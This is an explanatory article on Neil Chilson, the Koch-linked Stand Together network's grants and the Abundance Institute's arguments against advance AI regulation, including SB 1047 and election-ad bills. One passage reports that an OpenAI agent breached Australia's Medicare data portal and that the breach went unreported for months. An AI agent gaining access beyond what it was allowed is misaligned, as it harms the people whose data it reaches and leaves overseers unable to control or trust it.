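# Stand Together, Neil Chilson and the Abundance Institute in the AI policy debate

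## From the Federal Trade Commission to Stand Together's technology programme

Neil Chilson is an American lawyer and computer scientist who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a Utah nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies. He previously spent four years at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces competition and consumer-protection law, then worked on technology policy for Stand Together, the umbrella organisation of the charities, grantmakers and political groups built around the industrialist Charles Koch. Stand Together had a technology programme well before ChatGPT made AI regulation a national issue. The network paid for research and briefings by outside policy groups, and in January 2020 the programme's head was already objecting to proposals for light regulation of AI. In those years Chilson first made many of the arguments he now makes about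 AI, applying them to privacy and the large internet companies.

Three legal terms recur in that argument. Federal preemption is Congress's power to override state law with federal law. Since 1978, for example, a federal statute has barred states from regulating airline fares. Advance rules impose duties on a company before it releases a product, as when a drug maker must show regulators that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. After-the-fact enforcement imposes penalties or liability after someone is harmed, as when a driver sues the manufacturer over failed brakes. Most industries are subject to some mix of advance rules and later enforcement, and people who agree on the mix can still disagree about whether Congress or the states should set it.

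### The network and its money

The network changed its name from the Seminar Network to Stand Together in May 2019. According to the profile *Stand Together* on DeSmog, a website critical of the Kochs, the same reorganisation put political and policy campaigning under Americans for Prosperity, the network's advocacy group.

US tax law treats these bodies differently. Americans for Prosperity is a "social welfare" organisation under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. It may lobby without limit and may spend on elections so long as politics is not its main purpose, but its donors get no charitable deduction. Stand Together Trust, the network's grantmaking charity for research and policy work, is a 501(c)(3). Its donors can deduct their gifts, but it may lobby only a little and may not support or oppose candidates. The umbrella body was legally the Stand Together Chamber of Commerce in 2019.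 *2018 Seminar Network Chamber of Commerce IRS Form 990* (2020), from KochDocs, an archive run by critics of the network, gives its status as 501(c)(6), the category for business leagues, which may also lobby freely.

A think tank typically gets its money from the charitable side. Donors give to the Trust, and the Trust's staff choose grantees. The Trust lists its larger grants on its Form 990, the yearly public tax return of a US nonprofit, so anyone can trace them from there. Tracing a grant from the think tank's end is much harder, because most charities don't have to name their donors publicly. The Trust's own donors are private for the same reason. The closest thing to an account of them is a disclosure under an article by Chilson (2020), *Little Law and No New Regulator*, that tens of thousands of people supported Stand Together and about 700 of them provided most of the money.

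The Trust spent $41.1 million in 2020 and $158.7 million in 2024, according to the returns in ProPublica's *Stand Together Trust*. Much of the increase comes from a rearrangement inside the network. Stand Together Trust describes itself on an event page as "Formerly the Charles Koch Institute", but the two are legally separate corporations with separate tax numbers.

The corporation that trades as Stand Together Trust still has the legal name The Seminar Network, Inc., which Stand Together Trust (2025) gave on its return for 2024. It started life as Concerned Veterans for America, Inc., and changed its name on January 9, 2017, according to DeSmog. That history explains why the returns under its number begin so small, with revenue of $108,500 in fiscal 2015 and expenses of $10,616 the year after. The Charles Koch Institute dates from 2011 and later adopted the trading name Stand Together Fellowships.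 On its 2021 return, Stand Together Fellowships' *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, it listed the Trust as a separate grantmaker under its control. (The network's statements about who controls whom do not always match, as KochDocs' *Charles Koch's Nonprofits 2021 IRS 990 Tax Filings* (2022) points out.)

The Trust appears to have taken over the Institute's grantmaking. The Institute's spending collapsed in 2022, the same year the Trust's doubled. The yearly expenses below, in millions of dollars, come from ProPublica's page on the Trust and ProPublica's *Stand Together Fellowship*.

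| Year | Stand Together Trust | Charles Koch Institute / Stand Together Fellowships | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 41.1 | 54.6 | 95.7 |
| 2021 | 60.6 | 54.1 | 114.7 |
| 2022 | 124.2 | 4.7 | 128.9 |
| 2023 | 157.4 | 4.8 | 162.2 |
| 2024 | 158.7 | 3.0 | 161.7 |

The two bodies together spent about 70 percent more in 2024 than in 2020. This is a fairer measure of growth than the Trust's figures alone, though the sum would count some money twice if one body gave to the other. A search for the network's grants before 2022 has to cover both bodies' returns, and should also cover those of the Charles Koch Foundation, a third grantmaker, which spent $67.9 million in 2024 according to ProPublica's *Charles Koch Foundation*. All of these totals include schooling, criminal justice and much else, so none of them shows spending on technology alone.

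### Case-by-case enforcement at the FTC

Chilson joined the FTC in January 2014 from Wilkinson Barker Knauer, a telecommunications law firm. He became an adviser to Maureen Ohlhausen, a Republican commissioner. She took over as acting chairman in January 2017 and made him the agency's acting chief technologist that July. The post involved advising on the technical side of law enforcement and on policy recommendations. It also put him in charge of the agency's effort to understand "informational harms", according to the Benton Institute's *Acting FTC Chairman Ohlhausen Appoints Neil Chilson as Acting Chief Technologist*.

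That effort grew out of how the FTC works. The United States has no general federal privacy statute, so the agency relies mostly on a law that forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them. It can be unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Staff investigate a company, the commissioners vote on a complaint, and most companies settle by accepting an order that binds them for years. Other companies read the complaint and the order to learn which practices the FTC considers illegal.

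In February 2017, the FTC and the state of New Jersey alleged that the television maker Vizio had put software on 11 million internet-connected sets to record what people watched, second by second, and had sold the data without properly telling the owners. Vizio settled for $2.2 million and agreed to delete most of the older data and get clear consent before collecting more. No earlier rule specified that television makers needed such consent, but the settlement gave them good reason to think they did.

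Ohlhausen voted for the settlement but wrote separately about the count alleging that the tracking itself was unfair because viewing habits are sensitive information. She wrote that there might be good policy reasons to regard them that way, but the statutory test is whether a practice causes substantial injury, and the agency needed to examine more rigorously what that means for personal information. This is a hard question because a stolen card number costs its owner money, while a company that knows someone's taste in television may have done them no harm, or may have intruded on them in a way that matters even if they lose no money.

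The FTC held a public workshop on "informational injury" in December 2017, while Chilson was acting chief technologist. Participants discussed harms such as medical identity theft and the malicious publication of private details, and how an agency might measure them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's short biography, *Neil Chilson*, says he focused on informational injury in the post and set up the FTC's Blockchain Working Group, on the shared-ledger technology behind Bitcoin.

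Requiring proof of injury has consequences for both sides of the later AI debate. It protects useful products from regulators who act on a hunch, and it lets an agency learn the facts of an industry before it generalises. But it also means that regulators act only after the harm has happened. Vizio paid about 20 cents per television, long after it had sold the data, and a company that had known that figure in advance might well have sold the data anyway.

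### Blumenthal's programme and its grantees

Chilson worked at the FTC for four years from January 2014, so he left around the start of 2018. He became senior research fellow for technology and innovation at the Charles Koch Institute, though some of his biographies give the same title and name Stand Together as his employer. In that role he "guided technology policy-related grantmaking, scholarship, and education efforts", according to a biography published by the Senate Rules Committee, which does not name any grant that he chose or recommended. By 2023 he had moved to the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research centre at Utah State University, and the committee published the biography after that move.

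Jesse Blumenthal ran the programme as vice president for technology and innovation. His subjects, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Jesse Blumenthal*, were online speech and the cultural effects of technology, along with regulatory barriers in antitrust, privacy, health care, transport and telecommunications. In January 2020 Stand Together published his programme's "Principles for Continued American Tech Leadership" and advertised them on Facebook and Twitter. They were addressed to companies, an unusual choice for a network that had spent years lobbying governments. As Eggerton set them out in *Koch-Backed Business Group Releases Tech Principles*, they asked technology firms to do five things:

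- protect free speech and association
- act as responsible stewards of data
- welcome emerging technologies
- "respond to the regulatory threat"
- protect users from government surveillance

In *The Koch political network has given itself a new job*, by the Bloomberg reporter Ben Brody (2020), Blumenthal explained what this meant in practice. On speech, he praised Facebook for declining to fact-check political advertisements. On encryption, he backed Apple's refusal to build the government a way into locked iPhones, which the Trump administration was pressing for. He also said companies should stop using antitrust or regulation against their competitors. He called the practice "just corporate welfare," citing Yelp's complaints about Google and Google's own support for the 2015 net neutrality rules, which constrained broadband providers.

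Some companies and trade groups wanted the industry to accept light regulation of both privacy and AI to head off heavier rules, but Blumenthal thought that conceded too much. The principles did ask firms to post clear policies on how they use data and to be open about failures, which overlaps with what a privacy statute might demand. Under the principles, though, each company decides what its own policy says. The FTC can sue a company that breaks its published promises, since that is a clear case of deception, but it has little to enforce if the company promised little.

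Blumenthal told The Washington Times (2020) that the agenda was "industry and business model agnostic", and his criticism of Google and Yelp fits that description. The agenda also suited companies under pressure from Washington, and the Koch family had money in the sector. Brody reported that Koch's son Chase was investing heavily in technology startups and took an interest in shaping the network's views on technology. Neither fact shows that the investments led to the principles, which follow closely from positions on markets and speech that the network had held for decades.

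The grants went to organisations with quite different politics. The Institute's 2021 return lists $436,000 for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and $592,000 for the International Center for Law & Economics, which is generally sceptical of antitrust intervention. The centre-left New America received $249,000, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group that has long called for a federal privacy law, received $195,000. Engine, which represents startups in policy debates, received $70,000. The Center for Growth and Opportunity, Chilson's later employer, received $8,000 from the Institute itself.

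These figures show that money was given, but show less about what it paid for. Stand Together Fellowships listed "education" as the purpose of every grant. It said in a note that the grants let recipient organisations' staff attend its classes, and that its award letters prohibited using the money for lobbying or politics. The same note covers both an $8,000 grant and a $2.9 million one. R Street and New America work on many subjects besides technology, so the return doesn't show how much of their funding went to technology work.

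Engine is the exception, because the network has described that work itself. Stand Together's *Engine gives startups a voice in technology policy* credits the Trust with supporting a series of briefings for congressional staff that began in 2017. One session explained encryption through finger-painting, and in another, staff decided what they would remove from a website of their own. (The funder in 2017 was more likely the Charles Koch Institute, since the corporation now called the Trust spent only $425,265 in the year to July 2017.) The support expanded to research in 2020. Engine's first report, in April 2021, found that the average startup at the earliest stage of investment had about $55,000 a month to cover all its costs, and Engine's director argued that a new state or federal regulation could put such a firm at risk. The argument has force for small firms and has since become a standard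 objection to state AI laws, but it has little bearing on rules that apply only to the largest companies.

The grant to the Center for Democracy & Technology is harder to interpret. The centre and Stand Together disagreed about privacy legislation but agreed about encryption and government surveillance, so the programme most likely funded work on issues on which they agreed. The grant suggests that Stand Together was willing to support groups that did not share all its views.

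### Chilson's reply to the House antitrust report

The best example of Chilson's own reasoning from this period is *Little Law and No New Regulator*, which he published in December 2020. The paper discusses what the staff of the House antitrust subcommittee left out of their report on Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. The staff had investigated the companies for more than a year under the subcommittee's Democratic chairman, David Cicilline. Their 449-page report proposed measures including breaking up parts of the companies and making private antitrust suits easier to bring.

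Chilson wrote that the staff had described the four companies' conduct at length without applying the law to it. He thought they had avoided a conclusion because finding the conduct illegal would have undercut their own call for new laws, while finding it legal would have undercut the cases that the Justice Department, the FTC and the states were then preparing. He called the report "a political document, not a legal brief" because leaving the question open let the staff suggest that existing law was inadequate without having to show it.

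The observation about incentives is shrewd, but a congressional committee investigates partly to decide whether the law should change, and it does not need to prove a violation first. Chilson also overstated his case when he wrote that the staff wanted to overrule nearly every Supreme Court precedent on antitrust. The staff named particular decisions, including *Ohio v. American Express* and *Verizon v. Trinko*.

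The House staff's second omission, which pleased Chilson, was a new federal agency to regulate digital companies. Several recent proposals had called for one, including those from the Stigler Center at the University of Chicago and Harold Feld of the advocacy group Public Knowledge. Chilson suspected that the subcommittee did not want to lose jurisdiction to another committee, and that antitrust reformers were divided. Zephyr Teachout and Matt Stoller, both fierce critics of the large technology companies, also opposed a new agency, though Chilson noted that he disagreed with them on nearly everything else.

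Chilson objected that supporters of such an agency could not say what it would specialise in, since technology companies have widely varying businesses and many of the problems are not limited to four of them. He also objected that the companies would capture the agency, meaning that they would come to steer their own regulator. He held that specialised agencies are especially prone to capture and that a captured agency could be worse than none. The usual explanation for this vulnerability is that an agency overseeing one industry depends on it for information and often for staff. The risk is real, and people on the left have documented it as thoroughly as people on the right. But it has to be weighed against the risk that generalists may not understand a product well enough to see what is wrong with it, and Chilson does not attempt that comparison in his article.

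Chilson argued against a new technology regulator in The Washington Post in 2019 and again in a book chapter in 2020. In 2022 he wrote about what he called a coming onslaught of "algorithmic fairness" regulations. In May 2023 he argued in USA Today that a pause in AI development would be a mistake.

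## The founding, funding and arguments of the Abundance Institute

Chilson had helped distribute the network's money before he joined the Center for Growth and Opportunity, which received some of it. He joined under its executive director, Chris Koopman, who later founded the Abundance Institute. The center's *Neil Chilson, Former Chief Technologist at the Federal Trade Commission* announced that Chilson would study how different kinds of regulation help or hold back innovation, focusing on antitrust and technologies such as AI.

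Koopman is a lawyer who worked on policy in Washington and taught at George Mason University before moving to Utah in 2018 to help launch the centre. In the University of Utah's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership*, he recalls asking himself whether he wanted to keep observing problems in technology policy or fix them. He and several others then set up the institute as an independent nonprofit. It was active by March 2024, when Chilson and a colleague filed comments in its name. Chilson cites those comments in *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape* (2025), his testimony to a House subcommittee.

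The institute wants to create the cultural and political conditions in which new technologies can thrive, starting with AI and energy. By the time it announced a partnership with the University of Utah in March 2025, it had 12 advisers, economists, policy analysts and communicators, who write, make videos, hold events and meet officials at state capitols. Koopman says they advocate for "the businesses, industries, and innovators that don't exist yet". His main complaint about energy is delay. He says getting permits for a new power plant takes five to 15 years on average, and he expects the growth of AI to outpace that process.

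As partners, the University of Utah and the Abundance Institute will advise on barriers that keep new technologies off the market and share what they know about the technologies' risks and rewards, according to KSL's *University of Utah partners with Abundance Institute*. The university said it would contribute credibility, access to researchers who have run into regulatory obstacles, and help in publicising the university's strengths. That credibility is very useful to the institute, a young group that spends much of its time with legislators.

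The university's article illustrates the institute's outlook with old false alarms about reading in bed, bicycles and the radio, which people once feared would soften the brain. Other warnings, such as those about leaded petrol and asbestos, proved right, and it is often hard to tell early on whether a new warning is correct.

### The Stand Together grant

The institute's largest documented funder is the Stand Together network. Stand Together Trust's *2024 Form 990 Public Disclosure Copy* (2025) lists a grant of $5,720,600 to the institute for general operating costs. Civic Intelligence's *Utah Nonprofit Organizations*, an online directory, lists revenue of $7,096,663 from the institute's 2024 filing. If the two figures cover the same 12 months, the Trust supplied about 81 percent of the institute's income. The directory also lists assets of $1.5 million, about a fifth of that year's revenue,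 so the institute would have had little in reserve if the Trust had not renewed its support.

Only three of the Trust's 222 grantees received more than the institute that year: the VELA Education Fund, the free-speech group FIRE and Khan Academy. The institute received far more than other grantees that work on technology policy, several of which cover many other subjects.

| Grantee | Stand Together Trust grant, 2024 |
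|---|---|
| Abundance Institute | $5,720,600 |
| Cato Institute | $1,893,492 |
| Center for Growth and Opportunity | $395,318 |
| TechFreedom | $280,000 |
| Center for Democracy & Technology | $220,000 |
| R Street Institute | $215,908 |
| Technology Policy Institute | $80,000 |
| Engine | $75,000 |

A general operating grant pays for whatever the recipient does within its charitable purposes. It does not commit the institute to a position on any bill, but an organisation that gets most of its budget from one funder has a reason not to stray far from that funder's views. Chilson had left Stand Together by 2023, before the 2024 grant.

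The Trust's award letters contain the same ban on lobbying and politics as those of Stand Together Fellowships. Grantees can still do much to influence legislation, because US tax law's definition of lobbying excludes nonpartisan research and technical advice that a legislative committee requests in writing.

The return also shows that in 2024 the Trust received $63 million from the Charles Koch Charitable Fund, a private foundation, and $50 million from the Stand Together Foundation. These gifts equal about three-quarters of the $152.8 million in contributions that ProPublica records for that year. The Stand Together Foundation's own donors remain private.

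The Trust also has a small financial stake in AI. In 2024 it put $4.5 million into a partnership called Trust Ventures AI Fund, and its 99.8 percent share was worth $6.3 million at the end of the year. This was about 2 percent of the Trust's assets, and any gains belong to a charity, so it is weak evidence of a profit motive. Readers of the institute's work on AI might still want to know about it.

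### The wider abundance movement and its critics

Because of its name, the institute is easily confused with a movement that most people know from *Abundance*, a book by the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson. They published it in March 2025, a year after the institute's comments on AI models. Klein and Thompson write mainly for fellow liberals and argue that well-meant rules have made it too hard to build homes, clean energy and public transport. They want a government that is better at building these things. The institute shares their frustration with permits, but on AI it mostly wants government to hold back.

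The abundance movement's most persistent critic is the Revolving Door Project, a progressive group that tracks corporate influence on government. In November 2024, The American Prospect published the group's reporting as "The Abundance Agenda: Neoliberalism's Rebrand", which listed abundance groups with ties to corporate interests. One was the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank that the article said had received seed funding from Charles Koch. Later pieces listed on the group's *abundance agenda* page linked the movement to oil and technology companies and accused it of being hostile to unions.

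The Revolving Door Project published a longer report on the movement's funders in September 2025. In the announcement, *Who is Behind the Growing Abundance Movement* (2025), the group's director, Jeff Hauser, said Klein and Thompson's book was only a part of the movement. He accused wealthy people and groups with an interest in deregulation of attaching "their stale political agenda" to a popular idea. His colleague Henry Burke predicted that such funders would fill in the details the book had left out.

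The announcement does not name the Abundance Institute, but in the institute's case the Trust's grant firmly supports the charge about funding. The charge of rebranding fits less well, because the institute was using the name before the book came out and Chilson was making much the same case against a technology regulator in 2019. His record suggests that the network supported someone who already agreed with it, as most advocacy philanthropy does on the left and the right.

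### How much regulators can know

Chilson makes four independent arguments against most new AI rules. He argues that regulators know too little to write good rules in advance, that existing law already covers most harms, that rules written in advance protect large companies, and that the law should govern what people do with AI rather than the models themselves.

Chilson's doubts about regulators come from complexity theory, the study of systems whose behaviour nobody can work out from their parts alone. In *Neil Chilson Helps Turn Knowledge Into Benefits for Humanity*, an interview with Issues in Science and Technology, he traces this interest to a childhood fascination with James Gleick's book *Chaos* and with programs that draw fractals. He learned from them that a small change to a complex system can have effects of unpredictable size. He later wrote *Getting Out of Control*, a book on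 leadership in a complex world, and he applies the same lesson to government. In complex systems, he says, "you can have influence, but control is limited", and officials who believe they have control can magnify the unintended consequences of their actions.

Chilson has turned the idea into an exercise he calls legislative red teaming, after the security practice of attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Participants play roles such as a state attorney general, the head of an AI company or the leader of a civil-rights group. Each writes down the most selfish motive someone in that role could have, then looks for ways to exploit a particular bill. Chilson says engineers find this especially useful because they tend to expect a law to work as written, like code.

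The exercise is a sensible way to improve a bill, but the argument behind it does not settle whether to have one. Releasing a powerful technology to hundreds of millions of people is also an intervention in a complex system, and the company can't foresee the results either. For mistakes that can be undone, a defender of Chilson's view could give the good answer that markets correct them faster than legislatures do, since customers can leave a bad product while a bad statute may last for decades.

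Chilson's own favourite example includes a mild form of advance regulation. Utah lets a company that is unsure how existing rules apply to its AI product negotiate terms with the state's Department of Commerce. The first company to do so made an app to support teenagers' mental health, and it accepted guidance from regulators while developing the app. The department learned enough from the process to propose a bill on mental-health apps in general, and the legislature adopted a version of it. Chilson seems to object to broad rules that legislators write before anyone has such experience.

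### Existing law and irreversible harm

Chilson told Issues in Science and Technology that state legislators had introduced about a thousand AI bills in the months before the interview. He said many of them dealt with problems that other law already covers, while some identified real gaps. Laws against fraud and employment discrimination, for example, still apply when someone uses a chatbot or other software. He regards most AI disputes, including those over copyright, misinformation and privacy, as repeats of arguments he has been having for 20 years.

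He accepts that markets sometimes fail, and gives the example of a factory that pollutes a river and leaves other people to bear the cost. In such cases he wants policy to put the cost on the "least cost avoider", whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. This is a standard idea in the economics of law. Liability can often achieve it without a rule set in advance, because a factory that must pay for the damage has a reason to install a filter.

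Liability works less well when the possible damage exceeds what the company could pay. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of an accident that would cost other people $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can't lose more than the $10 billion it has, so its expected liability is only $10 million. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it no reason to spend more than $10 million on a precaution that could be worth up to $1 billion to everyone else. And if the accident kills people, no court can undo that harm.

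This is the most serious problem for Chilson's position, and his remarks about catastrophe in the interview don't resolve it. He rejects both the fear that technology is leading to doom and the hope that it will perfect humanity, because both imagine a world that reaches a final state and stops changing. That may be a fair criticism, but a disaster can kill a great many people without ending history, and the arithmetic above still applies to it.

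The arithmetic justifies an advance rule only if regulators know enough to identify a precaution that works. It has little bearing on misleading advertisements or biased hiring software, where the victims can sue and the company can pay. Someone could consistently want advance rules for the few most dangerous capabilities and agree with Chilson about nearly everything else.

### Competition and the cost of rules

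Chilson made his fullest argument about large companies on April 2, 2025, before the House antitrust subcommittee. He described AI as a stack of technologies. For example, a phone app may send requests to an OpenAI model, which runs on Microsoft's cloud, which runs on Nvidia's chips. He argued that competition was strong at every layer and that overregulation was the main threat to it.

Chilson supported the first part with a good deal of data:

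- An industry map for 2024 showed 2,011 companies in AI and data, 578 of them new since the previous year's edition.
- Amazon's share of the cloud market had fallen from 33 to 30 percent as Microsoft and Google gained.
- Venture capitalists had put $131.5 billion into AI startups in 2024.
- Eleven developers had produced models at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

He also cited DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheaply trained models had surprised the industry a few months earlier.

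These figures show that many companies were entering the business, especially to build applications. They are weaker evidence of competition in the layers underneath. The share of the cloud market that Amazon lost went mostly to two of the world's largest companies. The source for the GPT-4 comparison counts models trained with a similar amount of computing power, which doesn't measure how good the models were. Chilson acknowledged that models have strong economies of scale, because serving one more user costs little once a company has trained the model. Such economies often leave a market with a few large firms. He quoted a report that OpenAI was trying to raise $7 trillion to make its own chips as evidence that AI developers can respond to a chip bottleneck, but few startups have that option.

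He relied mainly on theory for the second part. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies often shape regulation to keep rivals out. Compliance also has fixed costs, such as lawyers and audits, which burden small firms more than large ones. Chilson thought President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had pushed the biggest developers towards a "soft standard-setting cabal" that would have put smaller ones at a disadvantage. Yet many of the signs of healthy competition he cited date from 2024, when the order was in force. This doesn't refute him, because the order placed few binding duties on companies, but his testimony contains no measurement of a rule reducing competition in AI.

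Like Engine's warning about startups, the fixed-cost argument is weak against a duty that applies only to the largest developers, since such a duty would, if anything, put incumbents at a disadvantage. Chilson's concern is more persuasive against rules that would apply to everyone, including developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. He argues that these models let small firms build on advanced AI without paying to train it, and notes that Lina Khan, Biden's FTC chair, and J.D. Vance have both recognised the models' value to competition.

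### Rules for uses or rules for models

Chilson asked Congress to override restrictive state AI laws and to divide responsibility between the developers of general-purpose models and the companies that deploy them in particular products. He also wanted a law limiting developers' liability when third parties misuse their models, and "safe harbor" provisions, which protect a company that follows a defined set of minimal practices. The reasoning is that a developer can't foresee every use of a model that may both translate menus and screen job applicants, and that the company screening the applicants knows much more about what could go wrong.

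That argument is convincing for hiring software, but less so when the danger is something the model can do for anyone who asks, such as helping to write malicious code. The developer can address that once, before release, while thousands of deployers would each have to address it separately. Under Chilson's own principle of the least cost avoider, responsibility would then fall on the developer. With an open-weight model, release is also the last chance to address it, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

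The proposed limits on liability also fit poorly with the rest of Chilson's case. If Congress is to forgo advance rules because the courts can deal with harm afterwards, it matters a great deal whom the courts can hold responsible. Chilson would leave the person who misuses a model liable, and often the deployer too. But a criminal may be untraceable or penniless, and a small deployer may be unable to pay. The developers who would gain from the limit include some of the richest companies in the industry, so Stigler's warning about the rules incumbents seek applies to liability shields too.

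### The Medicare portal breach

A recent case in Australia is a useful test of after-the-fact enforcement. The news outlet Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. Nobody told the government until September, according to the report. It also said the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

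Existing Australian law makes unauthorised access to restricted data a crime, which is consistent with Chilson's argument. But the offence requires intent and knowledge that the access is unauthorised, which would be hard to prove against a company if its agent broke in without being told to. A civil claim would need a loss to compensate, and the loss here was apparently small. Australia's data breach law puts the duty to notify mainly on the organisation that holds the data, which can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed.

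The small loss supports Chilson in one respect, since nothing irreversible seems to have happened and the government still had time to respond. It also exposes a weakness in relying on liability, because a near miss can reveal the same fault as a disaster and cost the company almost nothing. The silence between June and September also delayed any response by the Australian authorities. Requiring developers to report such incidents within days of discovering them could have shortened that delay, without regulators having to predict anything about the technology.

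## Opposition to particular state and federal AI rules

Chilson testified against federal AI bills before the Abundance Institute was founded. Since then, he and his colleagues have opposed or criticised rules in California, Colorado and Texas, and praised others in Utah, Montana and New York. Some of the rules they opposed apply to powerful models and others to particular uses of AI, so Chilson's preference for regulating uses only partly explains their positions.

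### Election advertising

On September 27, 2023, while at the Center for Growth and Opportunity, Chilson testified at a Senate Rules Committee hearing on AI and elections. He objected to two bills by the committee's chairwoman, Amy Klobuchar. S.1596 would have required a disclaimer on political advertisements containing images or video that generative AI had produced "in whole or in part". S.2770 would have barred people from distributing deceptive AI-generated media about federal candidates, and would have let the candidates sue.

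In *Testimony Before the United States Senate Committee on Rules and Administration* (2023), Chilson followed an imaginary advertisement from first idea to delivery. Its makers brainstormed with ChatGPT, translated the script with Google's software and erased power lines from a shot. He argued that nearly every advertisement involves some step like these, so campaigns would label everything and viewers would learn nothing from the labels. The words "in whole or in part" in S.1596 make that result plausible, although the bill's reference to generative AI would probably have excluded a camera's autofocus.

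Chilson was less careful with S.2770. The bill treated altered content as deceptive if it gave a reasonable person "a fundamentally different understanding or impression" of someone's appearance, speech or conduct. He quoted the phrase, then restated the test without "fundamentally" and concluded that most campaign advertisements could fall under it. Trimming a pause from an opponent's speech would hardly meet the test as written. He was right, though, that this part of the definition did not depend on whether the result was true, so an AI-generated voice reading something a candidate had written might have counted as deceptive.

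He wanted Congress to rely on defamation law and on private rules such as Google's requirement that advertisers disclose realistic synthetic content. But defamation suits can take years, and a candidate who wins one after election day doesn't get a new election. Klobuchar said at the hearing that "our laws need to keep up" with the technology's risks, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Trevor Potter of the Campaign Legal Center, a group that works on election law, called federal action urgent in *Statement of Trevor Potter* (2023).

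The committee advanced S.2770 and two related bills in May 2024. Truthdig's *Senate Panel Advances Bills to Combat AI in Elections* reported that Republicans on the panel supported only the one that would create voluntary guidelines for election officials. In *Testimony*, written to the committee on behalf of Americans for Prosperity, Czerniawski and Blackburn (2024) expressed "deep concerns" about the legislation. None of the bills became law before that Congress ended.

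Chilson has also objected to enforcement under existing law. In August 2023 he argued in National Review that a federal investigation of ChatGPT threatened free speech, according to the Senate Rules Committee's biography of him. The FTC was conducting that investigation under its consumer-protection powers, and he usually prefers that kind of enforcement to new rules.

### Comments on open-weight models

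Chilson and his colleague Rinehart argued in their 2023 *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)* that markets already hold software to account. They submitted the comment to the NTIA, which is part of the Commerce Department.

A biography on a Stand Together event page describes Chilson as the first person known to have submitted AI-written comments to a federal regulator in the name of AI bots. The biography does not give a date or identify the proceeding, so it is unclear which rule, if any, the comments opposed.

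The institute's first known filing, in March 2024, concerned open-weight models. President Biden's executive order on AI had required the NTIA to study their risks and recommend a policy. In *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)*, Chilson and Whitehair (2024) opposed any separate rules for these models. They argued that openness comes in many degrees, from published code to a public chat window, and that any legal line between "open" and "closed" would be arbitrary. They also disclosed that the institute had an interest in the matter, since it was building tools on an open model from the French company Mistral. The model was cheap, and using it spared the institute from depending on a company whose policies it might oppose.

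Chilson and Whitehair argued that publishing model weights is speech. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State* (1996), a federal district court held that the First Amendment protects the source code of encryption software. They reasoned that weights also convey information to a computer, so the government would need strong grounds to restrict their publication. The analogy is uncertain because programmers write source code partly for other people to read, while training produces weights as billions of numbers that almost nobody can interpret directly.

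In July 2024 the NTIA recommended against restricting open weights for now and told the government to keep monitoring the risks. That was close to what the institute and many companies and civil-liberties groups had wanted. Chilson had also testified against Biden's whole order that March. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

### California's SB 1047, clause by clause

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes such as a biological weapons attack. In June, Chilson and his colleague Taylor Barkley signed a letter opposing it, published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024). The ten signatories included staff of that centre and of the R Street Institute, both of which have received grants from the Stand Together network.

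Chilson returned to the bill that August in *Red Teaming AI Legislation* (2024), an essay on its near-final text. By then, legislators had removed the criminal penalties, the fees on developers and a proposed regulator called the Frontier Model Division. He acknowledged these changes and called the new version "clearly much less authoritarian", but he still opposed it.

The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. The June signatories warned that it could discourage startups, though few startups could have reached those thresholds. Their stronger argument was that a rival might train an equally capable model months later for less than $100 million and escape regulation. In August Chilson added that a state board could redefine the thresholds "without clear limits". The board could have changed the computing threshold from 2027,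 but not the $100 million minimum, which was set in the statute.

The June letter said developers would have to "guarantee" before training that nobody could misuse their models. Under the early text, this was roughly true only of developers seeking an optional exemption, and others could train without such a guarantee. One early clause, quoted in the commentary *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, barred release only if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. The August text required a written safety protocol and "reasonable care", so by then the objection no longer applied.

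Chilson tested the definition of "critical harm" with a story set in 2030. A security company sends out a faulty update after a checking tool that relies on a large AI model misses the error. The update disables millions of computers and causes $400 million in damage, and an ambitious prosecutor goes after the model's developer because it has the most money.

The bill's clause on cyberattacks required mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from an attack on critical infrastructure. The story does not meet that clause because it involves an accidental bug and a $400 million loss. But the next part of the definition included "other grave harms" to public safety and security of "comparable severity", and a prosecutor could plausibly argue that $400 million is comparable to $500 million, so Chilson had identified real vagueness in the bill. Causation would be harder to prove, since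 the model had to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm and in the story it only missed someone else's mistake.

Chilson predicted that after an accident, prosecutors would use the harm itself as evidence of carelessness. Under the final text, courts would have had to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it and how it compared with those of similar companies, so a careful developer would have had a defence. Chilson answered that companies often settle cases they might win. He pointed to Facebook, which paid the FTC $5 billion after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, when the agency could check the company's compliance with many procedural duties under an existing order. This is good evidence of how enforcers behave, but a company that can spend $100 million training one model can also afford to defend itself.

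Chilson worried that a hostile official could turn the requirement to file safety protocols into a requirement to get approval before training a model. He conceded that the bill's wording undercut this reading, since it required developers only to "transmit" a copy. An official could still have opened an investigation or asked a court to stop a project, but those powers are narrower than a veto over every model.

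The bill's text supports the objection about open-weight models better than it supports the other objections. The duty of care extended to versions of a model that other people had modified, and a developer who publishes weights cannot control those people. The bill did not ban open release, and its shutdown requirement covered only copies in the developer's control. But it left unclear how much a developer had to do before publishing, and Chilson feared that the state would issue guidance against publishing at all. Developers would have had to consider such guidance but not necessarily follow it.

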